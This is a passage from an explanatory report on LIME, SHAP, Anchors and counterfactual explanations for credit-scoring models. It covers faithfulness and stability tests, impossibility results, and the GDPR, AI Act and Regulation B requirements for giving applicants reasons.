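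Bouyahia and Kalogeratos therefore replace the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which turns a decision tree's sharp branches into gradual transitions. This raised R² on the house prices to 0.96, but an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.89 and is easier to read. The neural tree also fitted worse than the linear surrogate on another set of house prices (0.71 against 0.87), and its stability fell to 0.82 on images of handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that capturing detail inevitably brings some variation. An engineer may accept that, but an applicant who gets two different reasons on two days can reasonably doubt both.

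Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, replaces the coefficients with an if-then rule. It looks for a short set of conditions that almost always keeps the model's decision the same, whatever the other features are. A rule's precision is the share of altered copies satisfying it that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. For the refused applicant, "high debt" has a precision of 50% across the eight cases, while "high debt and a missed payment" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. The second rule describes her refusal better than any of the coefficients above because it shows that the two problems mattered together.

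The rule doesn't show how far she was above the threshold or how much each problem added. Anchors also estimates precision from samples, so even a perfect estimate is weaker than the guarantees that logic-based methods compute from the model itself. A case close to the decision boundary may need so many conditions that the rule applies to hardly anyone else. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos add that Anchors has difficulty when the model's output is more complicated than a simple category.

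Better sampling would not remove every error. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider models that apply different formulas to different groups. A lender might score employees on their income and self-employed people on their years in business. An employee's years in business then have no effect on her score, yet LIME and SHAP can both give them credit, even with exact computation and independent features, because both also use the model's scores for self-employed versions of her. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The credit is misleading as an account of how the model reached her score, but her years in business would matter if she became self-employed. Amoukou and Brunel's own method groups people for whom the same features matter and gives each person the group's importance values. It requires training an extra model for each feature, with that feature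 left out, and it measures how much a feature improves predictions rather than whether it raised or lowered one person's score.

### When to use LIME and when to use SHAP

The best evidence for LIME comes from finding faults in models that process text or images. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup messages with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. In another test, they trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 suggested snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations,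 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Neither discovery required precise coefficients. An engineer who sees snow highlighted in many pictures has found the fault, even if the exact patches vary from run to run. Words and patches are also easy to remove, whereas with SHAP someone must decide what should replace them. Still, LIME can only find causes that match the parts it divides an input into. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

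LIME can also be much cheaper. With Patel's settings, one KernelSHAP explanation takes 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 scores and one LIME explanation takes 5,000. At a cent per score, the lender would pay $600 for the KernelSHAP explanation and $50 for the LIME explanation.

SHAP is usually the better choice for tabular data when someone needs to know how much each feature contributed. Its values add up to the difference between the score and a stated reference, while LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that means nothing to an applicant. SHAP was also steadier in Patel's comparison, and TreeSHAP removes the sampling noise for tree models whose internals the team can access. LIME is better for showing how the score would respond to changes near this one case, provided the team has checked the kernel width, the fit and several seeds.

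The lender needs SHAP for the applicant who scored 0.75 only if it wants to divide her score among the inputs. An anchor-style rule is a shorter and more useful explanation of the refusal, and staff can check it against all eight possible applicants.

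## Testing whether an explanation is correct and stable

Nobody can check a reason given for a real model's decision against every possible applicant, and the correct attributions are usually unknown. Staff therefore have to test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly, by changing the inputs and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies. They test its stability by computing it again. They can't rely on how reasonable it sounds, because a loan officer who expects debt to matter most may accept an explanation that puts debt first even if the model barely uses debt.

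### Seven tests

The checks that take the least effort come first. Staff should resolve each failure before moving on, because a mistake such as explaining the wrong model version would invalidate every later result.

| Test | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the attributions | SHAP values sum to the score minus the reference score | The sum is off by more than rounding |
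| Repeat with new seeds | The main reasons keep their order and signs | Some runs put a different reason first |
| Change the background data | Two random samples of the same population give similar results | The main reason depends on the sample |
| Explain a model with a known answer | The features that the model uses get the credit | An unused feature gets credit |
| Randomise the model's weights | The attributions change substantially | The explanation looks much the same |
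| Remove the highest-ranked features | The score moves further than when staff remove random ones | The score hardly moves |
| Compare methods | Methods that answer the same question agree | They disagree even after staff have matched their settings |

These tests are meant to find unintentional errors, but a developer can also build a model to mislead explanation tools. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) mentions this risk alongside misleading and unstable explanations.

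### Sums, seeds and background data

The applicant's SHAP values of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, computed against someone who has no problems, correctly sum to 0.65, the difference between the two people's predicted probabilities. If they had summed to 3.29, staff would have known that the software had explained the log-odds instead of the probability.

SHAP values can add up to the right total even if that total is divided wrongly among the features. Giving the whole 0.65 to her short credit history, for example, would also pass this check. KernelSHAP forces the values to add up correctly however few combinations it samples, so passing is weak evidence that the values are accurate. LIME has no such total to check, so staff should compare the surrogate's score for her with the model's, for example 0.738 with 0.75.

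Repeating the calculation with new random seeds shows how much the attributions vary by chance, which is the noise floor that Patel measured. If two attributions differ by less than that, staff shouldn't tell an applicant that one reason mattered more than the other. The test can't detect an error that occurs in every run, so a tool that always returned "high debt" would pass even when debt wasn't the reason for the decision.

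Staff can also change the input slightly and measure how much the attributions change. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions for any input within a chosen distance of the original. The model can also cause a large value. *Why do explanations fail?* points out that a model's behaviour can change abruptly, and a faithful explanation then has to change with it. If the model's score jumps between an income of £30,000 and one of £30,100, staff should look at the model first.

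If staff change the background from past applicants in general to approved applicants only, the main reason can legitimately change, because they are now comparing the applicant with a different group. If the main reason changes when they draw a second random sample from the same past applicants, the samples are too small. Neither check reveals a fault that all the samples share, such as a database that omits everyone who withdrew an application.

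### Models with known answers and models with random weights

Staff can run the explanation tool on a formula they wrote themselves. Most methods give the right answer for a purely additive formula, so a useful test needs a joint effect between features or different formulas for different groups, like the models that Amoukou and Brunel analysed. Staff should also decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, because it depends on the type of SHAP. Marginal SHAP should give no credit to an unused copy of a feature, whereas conditional SHAP should give it some.

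Researchers can test an explanation method on a model trained to rely on a known cue. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers add a telltale word to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation method ranks that word among the most important. A lender could run the same test with a meaningless field on the application form. But a planted cue is usually strong and simple, so a method that finds it may still miss a weak effect spread over several features.

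Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer or cumulatively. The other trains the model on shuffled outcomes, so it has nothing real to learn. The explanation should change in both cases, because the model has changed. According to Sarpong and Commey, two methods for highlighting parts of an image, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first test. Their heat maps depended too little on what the model had learned, though they might have looked convincing.

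Sarpong and Commey's summary of the published evidence includes no results from these tests for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so a change in the weights that changes the outputs would probably change their explanations too. If either method failed, the more likely cause would be the surrounding software, for example if it returned a stored explanation.

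The lender can't access the vendor's weights, but it can feed the explanation tool false scores. Suppose staff give each type of applicant the score of the opposite type, so that the applicant with all three problems gets 0.10 and the one with none gets 0.75. The SHAP values for the applicant with all three problems should become −0.35, −0.25 and −0.05. If they don't change, the tool isn't using the scores. Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still describe the model inaccurately.

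### Removing features

A feature that matters should change the score when staff take it away. They can remove the highest-ranked features and see how far the score falls, or keep only those features and see whether the score survives. *Infidelity* turns this into a number. It is the average, over a chosen set of changes, of

(fall predicted by the attributions − actual fall)²

The table compares the applicant's SHAP values with the coefficients from LIME's narrowest setting, which are 0.50 for debt, 0.40 for the missed payment and 0.05 for the short history.

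| Change to her application | Actual fall in score | SHAP's prediction | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove high debt | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Remove the missed payment | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Remove both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

LIME is exact for the two single changes, and SHAP is exact for the double change. Over all three changes, infidelity is 0.015 for SHAP and 0.030 for LIME, but over the two single changes alone, it is 0.0225 for SHAP and zero for LIME. Which method scores better therefore depends on which changes are tested.

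Other measures have the same difficulty. In 2021, Verma and Dickerson complained in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* that the field had no agreed measure of quality and no standard benchmark. Sarpong and Commey cite weak correlations among several popular faithfulness measures. The method that ranks highest on one is often the lowest on another, so they recommend using several measures and reporting where the results disagree.

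Removing one feature at a time can miss a reason. Suppose the lender declines any applicant if either of two credit bureaus reports a missed payment, and both bureaus report one. Removing either report alone doesn't change the decision, so both appear unimportant, although together they caused the refusal. Staff have to remove related features as a group to find such a reason.

Removing features also creates unrealistic inputs, as marginal SHAP does. The score may fall because the altered application is unrealistic, even if the removed feature didn't matter. Sara Hooker and colleagues showed that such effects can account for all of a method's apparent faithfulness.

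Their remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), deletes the highest-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall much further than after deleting features at random. The new model is trained on incomplete records, so the test records resemble its training data. But every measurement requires training a new model, which a lender that rents its model can't do. ROAR also tests a different model from the one that refused the applicant. If a short credit history usually accompanies a missed payment, the new model can use the history instead, and accuracy may barely change even though the original model relied on the missed payment.

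### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't comparable.

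The team turned these complaints into six measures. Two of the applicant's SHAP explanations show how much the choice of measure matters. When the baseline is someone with no problems, her debt ranks first and her missed payment second. When the baseline is the mixed background, in which half the cases have high debt, the order is reversed. Both explanations have the same top two features with the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1. Neither feature is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. Two of the three pairs of features are in the same order, so pairwise agreement is 0.67. The rank correlation is 0.5.

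Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on tables, text and images. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples for the results to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

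| Data and model | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features, neural network | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, some cases had negative rank correlations |
| News articles, neural network | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position |
| Images, LIME against KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% agreement on the top features |
| Images, two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

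Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit data set with 20 features than on COMPAS. It was also at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. Some of the higher agreement figures are less reassuring than they look, because the COMPAS comparison used the top five of only seven features. Two lists of five chosen at random from seven would share 71% of their features on average.

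In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The team had chosen the pairs to cover different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. In 86% of the responses, participants settled the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

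Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, for example if they fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it, with an adjustable setting for how much they agree. This may make the model easier to explain, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because the model was trained to produce it.

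### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software would not remove every failure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background. It is *linear* if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

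Suppose a model predicts default risk from income alone. The average score is 0.50, and an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.40. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income must have an attribution of −0.10. The attribution would be the same whether her score would rise, fall or stay the same if she earned slightly more.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user looks at one feature's attribution and tries to tell which of two ways the model behaves near the case, for example whether the score rises or falls with income. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

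- The feature is continuous, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. It follows that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing:

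specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting that behaviour when the model has the alternative one. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. A rule with a guaranteed detection rate of 90% for rising scores can have a guaranteed rate of at most 10% for falling ones.

This result describes the worst case, and explanations of real models might be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. They changed one feature at a time to determine whether increasing it would raise the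 output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to answer these questions was about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

The result rules out using attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed a little, which is a common use of them, but it does not make SHAP's arithmetic wrong. It does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP recovers the local behaviour exactly, or to the lender's three yes-or-no features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

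For that purpose, they recommend changing the input and running the model again. If they know a limit on how steeply the output can change, they can calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting whether 5% changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. At one cent per score, that would cost the lender $200. By the same formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detection when testing a single feature.

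*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across retrained models, and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof is four lines long, and the authors have checked it by computer. Suppose one version of a model relies on missed payments and an equally accurate one relies on short credit histories instead. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change when the lender retrains the model. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes one version or leaves the two features tied. For correlated features, a tie may therefore be the most honest result the lender can report.

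### An irrelevant feature that comes first

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what happens when an input changes, while Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, test SHAP by whether a feature is *relevant* to the outcome. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal reason for the outcome, and *irrelevant* otherwise. A minimal reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. For the applicant who scored 0.75, high debt and a missed payment together form a minimal reason.

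Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, only three of which are relevant to the case. A simpler rule with the same structure shows how SHAP can rank the fourth feature first. Suppose the lender sends an application for a manual check if the applicant has no guarantor and at least one of the three problems (high debt, a missed payment or a short history). Another applicant has no guarantor and none of the problems, so the lender doesn't send hers.

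The only minimal reason is that she has none of the three problems. The result would have been the same with a guarantor, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

The SHAP calculation counts a check as 1 and no check as 0, and its background contains each of the 16 possible applicants once. Seven of the 16 get a check, so the average is 7/16, or 0.4375. The effect of learning that the applicant has no guarantor depends on how many problems staff have already ruled out.

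| Problems already ruled out | Chance of a check, guarantor unknown | Chance of a check, no guarantor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four features, Shapley's formula gives each row a total weight of 1/4, so the attribution for the missing guarantor is (0.4375 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.266. All four attributions must sum to 0 − 0.4375. That leaves −0.703 for the three problems, which the formula treats alike, so each gets −0.234. The missing guarantor has the largest attribution in absolute size, even though it is irrelevant.

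These values are exact, so more samples or a better algorithm would not change them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also gives cases in which a relevant feature gets exactly zero, and in some of them an irrelevant feature gets more. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. These proofs do not show how often this happens in real models, and the second paper leaves the distribution of such functions for later research.

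### How much a clearly stated question rescues

Defenders of attribution methods reply that many of these failures arise because nobody stated what question the explanation should answer. Sarpong and Commey argue that an explanation's dependence on its baseline (the reference case or background data) is a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the only correct one. According to *Why do explanations fail?*, LIME and SHAP can be expected to differ even when both are faithful, because they make different assumptions.

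This accounts for much of the disagreement problem. In Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value. Methods from different pairs disagreed. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches. Methods that measure similar things tended to produce similar explanations, as the defenders would predict.

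Sarpong and Commey propose first checking whether both methods answer the same question. Staff should confirm that the methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare how they treat unknown features and which baselines they use. Next, staff should estimate each method's sampling error by running it with many more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

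The reply also helps with the guarantor. A loan officer probably wants to know why this application wasn't sent for a manual check when others were. The natural background is then the seven types of applicant who are sent for a check. None of them has a guarantor either, so the guarantor's attribution becomes 0 and each absent problem gets −1/3. Even with the original background, staff could have left the missing guarantor out of the reasons, because it pushed towards a check and the application didn't get one.

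An irrelevant feature can still get credit even with a better background. Suppose the lender also checks applicants who have a guarantor and all three problems. The guarantor is still irrelevant to this applicant, but one of the eight types in the new background has a guarantor. The missing guarantor now gets 0.06 and each absent problem gets −0.35, so the ranking is right but the guarantor still gets some credit. Staff who need to be sure that every feature in an explanation is relevant should compute a minimal reason directly, if they have enough access to the model.

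Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies when the baseline is stated, because it holds for any baseline that meets their first assumption. Even if the applicant who earns £30,000 knows exactly which average the lender compared her with, she can't tell from the −0.10 attribution whether a small rise in income would help. Stating the baseline works as a defence here only if she asks instead how her score differs from the average.

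The defence also leaves users with the hardest part, which is knowing which question each method answers. Most participants in Krishna and colleagues' second study had used these tools at work, but they rarely had a principled way to choose among them.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting ten items, labelled R1 to R10, with any set of attributions. The lender might complete the list as follows for the applicant who scored 0.75.

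| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Vendor's version 3, seen only through its scores; the default risk, not the decision |
| R2. Features and display | Debt, missed payment and credit history, each yes or no; signed values, not rescaled |
| R3. Baseline | One applicant with no problems, who scores 0.10 |
| R4. Treatment of unknown features | Marginal: staff enter the baseline applicant's value |
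| R5. Combinations used | All eight |
| R6. Guarantees | The values sum to 0.65, and an unused feature would get zero; no guarantee about what would change the decision |
| R7. Approximation and seeds | Exact calculation, so no sampling error and no seed |
| R8. Randomisation check | The values changed sign when staff gave the tool reversed scores; no access to the weights |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.015 over three changes; identical when repeated |
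| R10. Known weaknesses | The values hide the joint effect of debt and the missed payment |

The checklist has no pass marks, so a team can complete it and still have a poor explanation. It does let another person repeat the calculation and see which question it answered. For R9, the lender should also list the three changes it tested, because testing only the two single changes would have raised the infidelity to 0.0225.

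## Giving reasons to reviewers and to the people affected

An auditor could use the completed checklist to repeat the calculation, but the applicant couldn't learn from it why the lender refused her, and it wouldn't help a loan officer decide whether to overrule the model. Somebody has to turn the attributions into a statement of reasons, and they can introduce errors even when every number is right.

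### From an attribution to a reason

Listing the applicant's features in order of their SHAP values (0.35, 0.25 and 0.05) produces this letter: "We declined your application because of your high debt, a recent missed payment and your short credit history." All three features did raise her score, but changing one feature at a time shows that the letter explains the refusal incorrectly.

| Change to her application | New score | Outcome |
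|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.25 | approve |
| No missed payment | 0.35 | approve |
| Longer credit history | 0.70 | decline |

Either low debt or a clean payment record would have been enough to get her approved. The SHAP list ranks one above the other and includes the length of her history, which made no difference. SHAP values can't show which changes would get her approved because the calculation doesn't use the approval threshold. If the lender declined everyone above 0.20, her SHAP values would be the same, but no single change would get her approved. She would need low debt together with either a clean payment record (0.15) or a longer history (0.20), so the length of her history would now matter.

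If SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, debt and the missed payment get 0.5 each, so the credit history drops off the list. But suppose a second lender declines anyone who has either problem. For the same applicant, SHAP again gives 0.5 to each. Nobody can tell from these values whether fixing either problem would be enough for approval, as at the first lender, or whether she would have to fix both, as at the second.

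The wording of a reason can also determine whether it is true. If a credit bureau attached a stranger's record to an applicant's file, "You missed a payment" is false, but "A credit bureau reported a missed payment" is still true and shows the applicant whom to complain to.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a way to give people reasons without opening the model. In the lender's case, the software looks for the altered application x′ that

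minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.50

where x is her application, f is the model and d measures how much has changed. If d counts the changed features, there are two answers at a distance of 1, low debt and no missed payment.

The method needs only the model's scores. With 30 yes-or-no features, testing every change to one or two features takes 465 runs, or $4.65 at one cent each. The harder part is choosing the distance measure d when features have different units. Someone has to decide whether owing £5,000 less is a smaller change than having two more years of credit history, because the model doesn't determine this.

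Having several correct explanations is also a problem. *Why do explanations fail?* warns that a set of counterfactuals can suggest contradictory actions, and that a company whose interests differ from the user's can pick the explanation that suits it. The lender could tell this applicant only about her debt, which may take years to pay off, and not mention the missed payment that she could dispute right away.

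A change on the form may not be something she can do in practice. She can't undo a missed payment, although it will eventually stop being recent. A counterfactual also describes only version 3 with a threshold of 0.50, so the lender can't promise that the same change will work later. With features such as income, the smallest sufficient change usually leaves the applicant just below the threshold, where a routine refresh could reverse the result, as it did for the 23 applications in Han's test. The lender should state the date and leave some margin.

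The applicant could receive any of three notices.

| Notice | What it says | What she can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | "Compared with an applicant who has none of these problems, high debt added 35 percentage points to your risk, a missed payment 25 and a short history 5" | See what raised her score | What would have changed the decision |
| Rule | "We decline everyone who has both high debt and a recent missed payment" | Check whether both are true of her | How far she was above the threshold |
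| Counterfactual | "We would have approved you with low debt, or without the missed payment" | Dispute the record or pay off the debt | Why those facts count against her |

The rule and the counterfactual fit together, because any change that gets her approved has to break the rule. A useful letter could combine them:

"We declined your application because you have high debt and a credit bureau reported a recent missed payment. We would not have declined it for either reason alone. If the report is wrong, you can ask the bureau to correct it and ask us to reassess you. We also considered the length of your credit history, but it did not affect the outcome."

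The letter contains no attributions. Staff could write it from the eight scores, and a lender with a real model could write a similar letter after testing the rule and both changes on the model version that made the decision.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (Article 15(1)(h)). This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit online. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

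A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that showed very good credit standing. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

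The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company owes this explanation even if its model is complicated. It also had to explain why the actual result differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

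Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual like this is therefore an acceptable way to explain a credit profile, but not a compulsory one. She must also be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, so the lender's letter should mention the credit history even though it didn't affect the outcome.

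A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that denied access as a rule whenever it would reveal such a secret. A vendor's refusal to discuss its model therefore doesn't settle what the customer may see. An applicant whose file shows someone else's missed payment would instead use a separate right under the same article, the right to check the data itself.

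These rules may still apply to the lender even though the loan officer signed the refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids that difficulty because it also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. The article, as quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask the deployer, here the lender, for an explanation if they believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to high-risk systems, which include those for assessing people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

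It is unclear when applicants can start using the right to an explanation. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the start date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has since postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, but the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), whose start date did not change. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but an applicant can probably do little with it until the classification rules apply. A court could read the two texts differently.

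Even then, the rules might not cover version 3, because the amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the Chapter III rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Separate terms apply to public authorities. The postponement also covers the vendor's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret its system's output. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied hiring systems built on other companies' models and concluded that gaps in what suppliers disclose weaken the deployer's oversight and ultimately affect the people being judged. A lender that uses a vendor's score is in much the same position, since it would owe the applicant an explanation that only the vendor can supply.

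Lawyers and consumer groups differ on how much Article 86 adds. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the article, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations that allow people to challenge a decision effectively. The SHAP list would do badly by that standard because an applicant can't contest "35 percentage points" the way she can contest a missed payment.

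### What US law requires

The US rules on credit are older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score, which is all the vendor's software reports, does not satisfy Regulation B.

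The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the lender must give the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Unlike the European court, it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

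The commentary also suggests, as one method of choosing reasons, selecting the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed. In SHAP, this means using those people as the background data. This lender's approved applicants closest to the threshold score 0.30 and 0.35, and all of them have high debt. Compared with them, SHAP gives the missed payment 0.40, the short history 0.025 and the debt nothing. A letter that followed this ranking would omit the debt, although the applicant would have been approved without it, and might include the history, which was irrelevant. The method suits scorecards that award separate points for each factor. When factors have a joint effect, the lender has to check the ranking against the other requirement, which is to leave out no principal reason.

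The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by saying that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if that wasn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of each circular before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

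A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

### Do explanations help the people who use them?

The law is based on the assumption that people can use the explanations they receive. Researchers have tested this mainly on people who make decisions with a model's help, such as loan officers. Their experiments measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while worsening another.

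Suppose that an officer reviews 100 applications and the model's advice is wrong on 10 of them. These figures are invented.

| | Officer sees only the score | Officer also sees an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model's advice (trust) | 85 | 95 |
| Catches the model's mistakes (error detection) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Wrongly overrules good advice | 9 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Decides correctly (decision accuracy) | 87 | 91 |

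The explanation raises accuracy from 87 to 91 and halves the number of mistakes the officer catches. A manager would probably call it a success, but the officer is now less likely to notice an error in an applicant's file. The fourth outcome, understanding, needs its own test, such as asking the officer to predict the model's score for a new application.

Even data scientists misread explanation tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a generalised additive model, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too readily. *Why do explanations fail?* cites this work as evidence that people misuse SHAP because they don't know how it works. A loan officer with the same bar chart and no training will probably do no better.

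In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they were no better than the others at judging when to follow its estimates.

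Explanations usually increase trust, which is easy to measure but easily mistaken for success. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. According to the research reviewed in *Why do explanations fail?*, simply providing an explanation can raise trust whatever its quality, and people find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. A lender could therefore make its refusals more convincing just by lengthening the explanations.

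A 2025 trial, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, shows what such studies measure. It asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to order before an operation. They gave a first answer, saw the model's recommendation and then gave a final one. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

A doctor who starts at two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has moved halfway towards the recommendation, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. The written explanation made the advice more persuasive. But the weight rises just as much when a doctor follows bad advice, so the result can't show whether patients would have received the right amount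 of blood.

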